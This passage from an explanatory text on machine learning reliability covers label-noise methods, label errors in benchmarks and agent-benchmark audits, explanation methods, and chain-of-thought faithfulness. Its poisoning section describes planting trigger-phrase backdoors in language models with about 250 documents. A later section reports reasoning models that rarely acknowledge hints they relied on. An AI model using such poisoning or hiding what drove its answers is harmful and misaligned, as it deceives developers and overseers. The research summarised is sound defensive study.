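The result also undermined a standard explanation of why networks work on new data, which is that they can represent only fairly simple rules. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes, a learner restricted to simple rules would have failed to fit random labels and shown a high training error. Networks can still learn something from training on random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks trained this way and then retrained on new images sometimes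 benefited from the first round because they had learned something about the images, but under other settings the first round harmed them.

Neural networks tend to learn the easy, mostly correctly labelled examples first and memorise the wrong labels later. One of the three methods below depends on that order.

### Loss correction

Patrini and colleagues keep all the training examples but change how the loss treats them. Their "forward" correction works as follows:

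1. Train an ordinary network on the recorded labels.
2. For each class, find the example that the network most confidently assigns to it, and assume that this example certainly belongs to the class.
3. Use the network's probabilities for that example as the class's row of T. If the clearest pneumonia X-ray gets 40% for "healthy" and 60% for "ill", the row is (0.4, 0.6).
4. Train a new network. Before computing each loss, use T to convert its prediction of the true label into a prediction of the recorded one.

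In symbols, the loss for a recorded label ỹ is

$$-\log \sum_j T_{j\tilde y}\; \hat p(y=j\mid x)$$

Suppose the new network predicts a 90% chance that a patient has pneumonia. The chance of an "ill" record is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, and the chance of a "healthy" record is 46%. If the record is "healthy", the corrected loss is 0.78, compared with 2.30 for the ordinary loss, so the correction greatly reduces the penalty for disagreeing with a kind of label that is often wrong.

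A "backward" correction leaves the predictions unchanged and multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. In the same example, a patient recorded as ill gets a loss of 5/3 × loss(ill) − 2/3 × loss(healthy), and a patient recorded as healthy gets the ordinary loss. Averaged over the radiologists' errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. But it can be negative for individual patients. For a patient recorded as ill with a predicted probability of illness of 90%, it is −1.36, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches 100%. The forward correction did better in the experiments.

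Both versions assume that flips depend only on the class. Estimating T also requires a network that has learned the noisy probabilities accurately, and at least one example of each class whose true label is certain. If the clearest pneumonia X-ray has only an 80% chance of being pneumonia, the network gives it a 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% chance of being labeled pneumonia, and the developer concludes that radiologists miss 52% of cases rather than 40%. From the recorded labels alone, the developer can't tell whether radiologists miss more cases or the X-ray is ambiguous, just as the two unknowns in the epidemic model couldn't be separated using early case counts.

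Patrini and colleagues found that estimating T was the main obstacle to near-perfect results. They still set a new record on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. Later researchers have tried to drop the assumption that label errors depend only on the true class. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that estimates a separate matrix for each case, using a selected set of "distilled" examples.

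### Selecting low-loss examples

Co-teaching avoids the matrix altogether by leaving out examples whose labels look wrong. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks side by side:

1. Start two networks of the same design from different random parameters.
2. Give both the same small batch of training examples.
3. Have each network compute its loss on every example and pick the ones with the lowest losses.
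4. Train each network only on the examples that the other one picked.
5. Keep almost everything at first, then gradually drop more over the first ten passes through the data, until the dropped share equals the noise rate.

A network that has learned mostly correct patterns will have a high loss on examples with wrong labels. The schedule removes those examples before the networks memorise them. A single network selecting its own examples would keep training on its own mistakes, while two networks tend to make different mistakes.

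The researchers tested this by adding label errors to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the last row of the table, mislabelled examples of a digit always get the same neighbouring class, which imitates people confusing similar things.

| Errors added | Ordinary training | Forward loss correction | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94.1% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| 50%, random | 66.1% | 79.6% | 91.3% |
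| 45%, to one other class | 56.5% | 0.2% | 87.6% |

Loss correction performed best when there were few errors, but in the last row its accuracy fell far below the 10% expected from guessing. This means that the network systematically gave the wrong digit, probably because the estimated matrix had swapped each digit with its neighbour. Co-teaching had an advantage in these tests because the researchers gave it the true noise rate. They suggest that others estimate the rate from validation data.

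Co-teaching assumes that a low loss means a correct label, which requires networks that are already fairly reliable. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) notes this requirement and reports that it is more stable to train both networks normally first, with a technique that limits how much detail they can store, and to use co-teaching only for fine-tuning.

Even a reliable network can select badly. If someone had labelled every X-ray from one machine "healthy", the network could learn that rule easily, and the wrong labels would have low losses. Correct labels on unusual patients can have high ones. At Hospital A, a model that relies on the portable machine's marker has high losses on ill patients without the marker, so co-teaching might drop the very patients who could teach it to look at the lungs. (Group DRO would give those patients more weight,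 a clash taken up under conflicts between the properties.)

### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for the wrong labels so that people can check them. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced the method, which estimates how often each true label occurs with each recorded one:

1. Split the data into parts and train a model on all but one of them, then repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
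2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the examples recorded as belonging to it. This is the class's threshold.
3. If an example's probability for some class reaches that class's threshold, count the example as probably belonging there. If it reaches several, choose the most probable.
4. Compare these guesses with the recorded labels, to estimate the share of examples that are wrong.
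5. Rank the examples by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other, and flag that share of them from the bottom of the list.

The separate thresholds matter when one class has more missing labels than another. If radiologists miss 40% of pneumonia cases, a model trained on their records rarely gives anyone more than a 60% chance of pneumonia. Suppose the model gives patients recorded as ill an average 50% chance of pneumonia, and patients recorded as healthy an average 95% chance of being healthy. The thresholds are then 50% for pneumonia and 95% for healthy. If the model gives a patient recorded as healthy a 55% chance of pneumonia and a 45% chance of being healthy, the patient reaches only the pneumonia threshold, so the record counts as a probable error.

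Like loss correction, the method assumes that errors depend only on the true class, and it needs reasonably good probabilities. It can also mistake a difficult example for a mislabelled one, so a hospital should send flagged X-rays to a radiologist rather than delete them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the images the method flagged in CIFAR-10 with records of how people had labelled each image, and found that the flagged images did not match the ones people disagreed about.

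### Errors in test sets

Researchers deliberately added most of the label errors in these experiments. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, explain why this is hard to avoid. Researchers can add artificial errors to clean training data and test on clean data, but if they train on data with natural errors, their test data probably contain such errors too. Much of the evidence on natural errors therefore comes from people who rechecked the labels.

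Three researchers used confident learning to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets, mostly in their test sets. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged examples. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

| Dataset | Contents | Estimated share of wrong labels |
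|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
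| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.12% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the method did not flag. When experts later examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found problems with 16% of them, which would bring ImageNet's total to about 20%. Many of these pictures show several objects or fit none of the classes well, so calling their labels wrong is a little too strong. The experts initially agreed on only 77% of the images.

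Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the images whose labels the workers had replaced. On those images, NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The paper attributes this to large models having learned to reproduce the annotators' habitual mistakes. If about 9% of the test images had such errors, instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50.

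This is weaker evidence against large models than it looks. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50's predictions to find the errors, and each corrected label was one that this network had suggested and the workers had accepted. ResNet-50 was therefore almost certain to do well on those images, and ResNet-18 may have benefited too because its architecture is similar. The researchers leave open why the larger models did worse.

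### How a wrong answer key distorts the results

The version of the pneumonia model that flags 180 of 1,000 patients correctly gives each of them a 50% chance of being ill. If the test labels miss 40% of pneumonia cases at random, only 54 of the 90 flagged patients who are ill are labelled as ill. The model then seems to be right about only 30% of the patients it flags, so its correct 50% estimate looks overconfident. Its measured accuracy also falls from 90% to 86.8%.

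Recalibrating the model on these labels would make its probabilities worse. If the training labels had the same fault, a model that learned to output 30% would look perfectly calibrated. Testing on more patients from the same records would not reveal the problem.

Wrong answer keys can also give the worse model a higher score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. Model A answers 900 of the other 950 correctly and matches none of the wrong keys, so it scores 90%. Model B answers only 870 of the 950 correctly but matches 40 of the wrong keys, so it scores 91%.

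### Audits of agent benchmarks

Faulty answer keys are a much bigger problem in tests of AI agents, because the key for a single task may involve a policy document, a database and a simulated customer. The audit of τ-bench in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) led Rabanser and colleagues to exclude 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks as faulty.

In one task, the answer key required the agent to send a passenger a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking, and this passenger wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task. Other tasks had instructions that were too vague, such as one to pay with "the credit card" when the customer had two on file and the benchmark accepted only one.

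Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and ran three models on both versions.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

With clearer instructions and corrected answer keys, GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. Some of the gain must come from the clearer instructions, but the results do not show how much.

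A second team, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere, audited the same 50 tasks before learning of the first audit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports faults in 25 of them: nine had answer keys that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, which is good agreement for work of this kind, but they disagreed about whether the other nine were fair.

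Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents succeeded in all five attempts on only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. Some of this difference comes from the search method, because the team started with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing hard tasks raises any score. But the team also checked each task by hand, and a task that stronger agents fail more often than weaker ones is suspect.

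Language models helped the team search for faults but could not replace it. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and caught 92% of the faults that the team had confirmed, but about a third of its flags were false alarms by the team's standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks and caught 96% of the confirmed faults, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms.

Rabanser and colleagues compared reliability on the full benchmark and on the 26 tasks left after the first audit. Calibration improved most. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that fails an impossible task every time is scored as perfectly consistent.

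More recent audits show that τ-bench is not a freak case:

- *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. It found 68 wrong, or 34%, with a margin of error of about six or seven points. BIRD's own team had revised the benchmark in November 2025 after a manual review, and 47 of the 68 errors survived that revision.
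- The makers of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reviewed all 580 of their tasks before release and found that 101 needed correction.
- In *ATBench* (2026), reviewers checked labels on 1,000 records of agents at work. They changed only 5 labels for whether the agent had behaved safely, but 165 of the more detailed ones, such as what had caused the failure.

The last result suggests that label error rates depend heavily on how fine a distinction the label makes. Label errors also matter more as models improve. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect model would score about 95%, so differences between models near that level may reflect little more than the label errors.

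### Poisoning

Deliberate contamination differs from accidental error because an attacker chooses the examples that do the most damage. Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

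In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a small number of malicious documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor, set off by a trigger phrase, in every model, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the malicious documents made up only 0.00016% of its data, yet it was no harder to poison.

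The backdoor in the main experiment only made the models produce gibberish, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so the figure of 250 may not apply to them or to more complicated behaviour. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But the number of poisoned examples still mattered more than their percentage when Souly and colleagues poisoned the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. Developers therefore cannot rely on the quantity of clean data to dilute an attack.

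Robust statistics can defend against some kinds of contamination, most simply by using a median instead of a mean. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together. Each proposes a change to a parameter, and a central server averages the proposals. Nine hospitals propose changes close to 1, and an attacker who controls the tenth proposes −1,000. The mean is about −99, but the median is still close to 1.

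In Huber's model, a share ε of the values is contaminated. An attacker who controls those values can move the mean as far as they like, however small ε is, but can push the median only as far as the 0.5/(1 − ε) quantile of the clean data. With 5% contamination, that is the 52.6th percentile, or 0.07 standard deviations from the centre if the clean values follow a normal distribution. With 20%, it is 0.32 standard deviations. At 50%, the median no longer offers protection, because the attacker supplies half of the values.

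The median has a drawback even when nobody attacks. If one honest hospital treats mostly children, its proposals may differ from those of the other nine, and the median will largely ignore them.

It also does little against a backdoor. Malicious documents may make up nearly all of the text that contains the trigger, even if they are a tiny share of the training text. For inputs with the trigger, ε is then close to 1, far beyond what a median can tolerate.

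## Explaining a model's decisions

A test score doesn't show why a model gives the answers it does. A model that reads chest X-rays could be basing its answers on the patient's lungs, a marker on the image or a trigger that an attacker planted. People who need to know the reason can build a model simple enough to read, or train any model and use a separate method to explain its answers afterwards.

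### Readable models and added explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It applies the first rule that fits:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
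2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is the whole model, which an algorithm called CORELS found by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule is included only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Other readable models include short decision trees, scoring systems that add up a few points, and additive models, which fit one curve per feature and sum the results.

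People can't understand a neural network by reading its millions of parameters, so developers use post-hoc explanations, which they produce after training. LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each and fits a simple linear model to the results. A saliency map colours the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the output.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed, and plausible if it makes sense to the reader. The model at Hospital A uses only the portable machine's marker, so a map that highlights the lungs would be plausible but unfaithful. A developer would want to see a map that highlights the marker because it would look odd. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish between a model's predictive accuracy, an explanation's "descriptive accuracy",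 and the explanation's relevance to a particular audience.

An explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may still be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model could match the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not use it.

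What a good explanation must contain depends on who wants it:

| Reader | Purpose | What the reader needs to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Debugging | Which features the model uses, including ones nobody expected |
| Patient, defendant or loan applicant | Contesting a decision | Which facts led to it, and whether they were correct |
| Radiologist | Deciding whether to rely on an answer | Whether this answer is likely to be right |

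Whatever right to an explanation the law gives them, people contesting a COMPAS score may mostly need to check its inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

### Shapley values

The most popular way to divide a prediction among features comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it in 1953 to divide a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when it has only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i, out of n features in the set N, is

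$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In words, add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when i arrives, and average over every possible order.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a cloudy patch in one lung and a marker from the portable X-ray machine. The model's predicted probability of pneumonia is 0.1 with both blanked out, 0.4 with only the patch visible, 0.3 with only the marker visible, and 0.9 with both visible.

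| Order | Change due to A | Change due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. One feature adds 0.3 on its own and the other adds 0.2. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, so the formula splits it equally between them.

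That split loses information. A second model with outputs of 0.1, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.9 has no interaction between its features, yet its Shapley values are also 0.45 and 0.35. If a developer erases the marker, the first model's output falls to 0.4 and the second's only to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first model's diagnosis changes.

With 20 features there are over a million subsets, so the usual software, SHAP, estimates the Shapley values from a sample of the subsets. Calculating them also requires deciding what "without a feature" means. SHAP typically replaces the feature's value with values from other examples, known as the baseline, and changing the baseline changes the Shapley values.

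### Gradients, counterfactuals and training examples

The gradient, which measures the effect of a slight change in a feature, can be zero for a feature that mattered a great deal, if the output has already reached its ceiling. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x̄, often a black image, to the real input x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

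As with Shapley values, the results add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, and they depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, for example, any black pixel gets a value of zero, even if the model relies heavily on that pixel being black.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision, such as having $1,000 less debt when applying for a loan. This kind of explanation suits an applicant who wants to know what to do next. Rudin objects that the "smallest" change differs from person to person, since one applicant may find it easier to pay off $1,000 and another to change jobs. Counterfactual explanations often fail for images, because the smallest change that reverses a diagnosis may be an adversarial perturbation too faint to see.

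Developers can also trace a prediction to the training examples that influenced it, which could reveal a mislabelled X-ray. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Retraining for every example takes too much computation, so practical methods approximate the effect. One example's influence may also be smaller than the variation between training runs that D'Amour and colleagues measured.

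### Maps that ignore the model

Researchers can't directly check whether an explanation of a network's answer is faithful, because they don't have access to the true reasons for the answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) checked saliency maps indirectly by destroying what a network had learned and seeing whether its map changed. They replaced the weights of an image classifier trained on ImageNet with random numbers in 17 stages, starting from the layers nearest the output. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

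Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, produced the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomized. So did Guided GradCAM, which builds on it. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. Results for integrated gradients were mixed. A bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

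In a separate test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit's strokes, as it might for a network that had learned to recognise digits. The methods that failed produced pictures much like those of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. People find such pictures convincing because they would also look at the edges of a bird.

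*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. When an image shows a single object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight that object. In the paper's experiments, Guided Backpropagation passed the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A map may therefore stay the same because the task is easy, not because the method is useless. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method works, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about what the model used.

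### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explained models. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The team then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP, which score whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. On the COMPAS data, the methods agreed somewhat more about which five features mattered most. But the data has only seven features, so two methods choosing at random would share 71% of their top five on average.

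Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. If a model multiplies age by a large weight and a patient is of exactly average age, the gradient for age is large but the Shapley value for age is zero. The gradient measures how the model's output would change if the patient were slightly older, while the Shapley value compares this patient with the average one. Krishna and colleagues found disagreement even for logistic regression, whose weights can be read directly.

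Users often don't know which question they are asking. In an online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. When they had to choose, they picked SHAP 67% of the time and the product of gradient and input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, which amounts to choosing by plausibility. Fourteen people said they had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to resolve the conflicts, five had no way to resolve them, and two tried to measure faithfulness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, though methods can also agree on a wrong explanation.

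### The impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some common interpretations of these scores are unreliable for any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

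Suppose a user wants to know something about the model's behaviour near one input, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased. For any rule that decides this from the scores alone,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where both figures are for the worst case over all the models the user might have. A coin toss achieves equality, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

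Suppose, for example, that a model's only feature is age, and that its output is 0.3 for both the baseline, a 40-year-old, and the patient, who is 70. Between those ages, the output could fall until 55 and then rise, or rise until 55 and then fall. Completeness requires the score for age to be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 in both cases. Someone who reads zero as "age doesn't matter" is wrong in both cases, and cannot tell from the score whether the output would be higher for a patient of 71. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a published analysis of cancer trials in which Shapley values near zero were interpreted this way, as a sign that an entry requirement had no effect on survival.

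The proof applies to classes of models flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the input, which includes neural networks but not linear models. It also concerns the worst case, so the methods might work better on trained networks. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and to detect whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

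Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, a few queries are enough to test one feature. For a 5% change in a feature and a 1% change in output, the paper's formula gives 92% sensitivity after five queries. For ten pixels that may act together, the number of queries rises to about 20,000. As with any stress test, the developer first has to suspect the right feature.

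Despite the theorem, Shapley values are a correct way to divide a prediction fairly among the input features, but most people who use them want to know something else.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin concludes from problems like these that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For most high-stakes problems, a readable model can be about as accurate as a black box.
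2. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, or it would be the model itself and nobody would need the black box.
3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
4. Black boxes cause practical errors, because people mistype inputs and can't tell which facts the model has already counted.
5. Companies profit from secrecy and don't bear the cost of wrong predictions, so the market won't fix this.

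Rudin suggests banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require developers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

**Accuracy.** Rudin's best evidence is that the short rule list above was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, while reading the results and correcting the data improved accuracy significantly. Rudin also argues from theory that limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. D'Amour and colleagues call this existence of many similarly accurate models underspecification, and treat it as a problem.

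Later comparisons on tabular data mostly support the premise. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets, where 1 is a perfect score. The table shows three of these datasets.

| Model | Dataset AD | Dataset GE | Dataset CO |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.815 | 0.638 | 0.942 |
| Decision tree | 0.787 | 0.448 | 0.844 |
| XNNTab (network designed to be readable) | 0.795 | 0.634 | 0.878 |

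A developer who tried only the decision tree on GE would have concluded that readable models perform much worse. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. Rudin concedes this kind of drawback but thinks it is worth accepting when the stakes are high. Additive models also lose accuracy where many features interact, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

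*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) notes that the premise is weakest for images, text and speech, where large networks produced most of the breakthroughs. Rudin's answer for images is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's throat. Its accuracy was close to that of the networks it was built on. But the user sees only that the network rated two patches as similar, and has to guess whether the similarity lies in colour, texture or lighting.

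Some supposedly interpretable models aren't readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular additive models learn curves too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject, and proposes using much smoother curves. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at spotting a model's mistakes.

**Faithfulness.** "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, and an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. This is a fair criticism of methods like LIME, which build a second model to imitate the first. It is weaker against explanations in general, because an explanation can be true without being complete. For example, if erasing the marker lowers the model's output from 0.9 to 0.4, reporting that accurately describes part of the model's behavior.

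*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) adds that doctors often misdescribe how they reached a judgement, yet colleagues rely on their accounts. Scientists likewise learn from idealised models that are literally false. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that common post-hoc methods give developers ways to check a classifier's decisions. These replies show that an imperfect explanation can be useful, but someone still has to show that a particular explanation is useful, and the tests above give little reason to assume so.

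A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not how the network used them. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Location alone can still be enough for debugging. Rudin concedes some value to post-hoc methods, saying that Zech and colleagues would have noticed their model's supposed use of the word "portable" sooner with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model".

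Rudin's policy proposals depend mainly on the premise that a readable model can be as accurate as a black box. When it is, there is little reason to prefer the black box, even if post-hoc explanations are better than Rudin thinks. If the readable model is less accurate, a hospital has to weigh the additional diagnoses it would miss against the errors it couldn't find in the black box. Reporting the accuracy of both models, as the weaker proposal requires, would at least show whether the hospital faces this tradeoff.

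### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help a radiologist decide whether to accept a model's answer. The radiologist may still accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance).

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of displaying advice based on several kinds of data. People relied on the advice appropriately in 61.8% of cases with the overall advice alone, 63.1% with separate advice for each kind of data, 63.9% with written explanations and 66.9% with both. The gains came from people following the advice more often, but they did not get any better at telling good advice from bad.

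People can make the right choice more often just by following more of a model's advice, even if they can't tell when it is wrong. Suppose the advice is right 75% of the time and a person follows 70% of it at random. They accept correct advice in 52.5% of cases and reject wrong advice in 7.5%, so they make the right choice 60% of the time. Following 80% at random raises that to 65%. If the advice were usually wrong, as it might be after a distribution shift, following more of it would lower the figure.

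Other results are mixed. Hatherley and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Senoner and others in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Saliency maps improved their accuracy by 4.7 percentage points compared with the black-box system alone, and the radiologists were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. The same review cites a study in which explanations sometimes increased uncritical reliance, another in which teams did worse with explanations than without, and a third in which people reported similar trust when the explanation contained no information.

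Explanations may succeed or fail depending on whether people can check them against something they know. A radiologist, for example, can look at the highlighted part of the lung. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study of language models in which explanations made people rely on answers more, while links to sources helped them reject wrong ones. According to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people are also more likely to question a system when its visual and written explanations conflict.

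Making people think first can also help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. But people tend to rate such interventions less favourably, as *Is That Clear?* notes, so a company that chooses its display by customer satisfaction may choose a less effective one. If the radiologist only needs to know how likely an answer is to be right, a calibrated probability helps more directly than an explanation.

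### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This looks much more like an explanation than a heat map does. The text can affect the answer, because the model generates each new word from everything before it, but it may not include everything that affected the answer.

In the standard test of faithful reasoning, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that suggests a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, so faithful reasoning should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and others, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, so someone reading their chains of thought would usually have found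 an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

Models trained to reason at length seem to explain their decisions more faithfully than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three such models were substantially more faithful, but the study used only one kind of hint, which encourages a model to agree with the user.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates several properties that "faithful" can refer to when it describes a model's reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that influenced the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. Reasoning that leaves out a hint that influenced the answer is incomplete. Reasoning that the model writes after it has in effect settled on an answer is not necessary in this sense, even if every step is valid.

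Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. The results vary by task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't get the answer without it. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and others in which models often kept writing long after their answer was fixed. A long calculation may be impossible without written intermediate results, while a model may be able to answer an easy question without writing any.

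This makes the hint experiments less discouraging than they first appear, because a model can copy a suggested option without writing out any steps. But the experiments are still a bad sign for detecting when a user's opinion or a spurious feature sways a model, because those influences don't require written steps either.

### Looking at internal activations

If the text may omit a cause, researchers can look for it in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it runs. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classified all 144 proceedings papers from six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing. Papers on explainability fell from five in 2021 to two in 2025, then rose to 13 in 2026, mostly because of work on activations.

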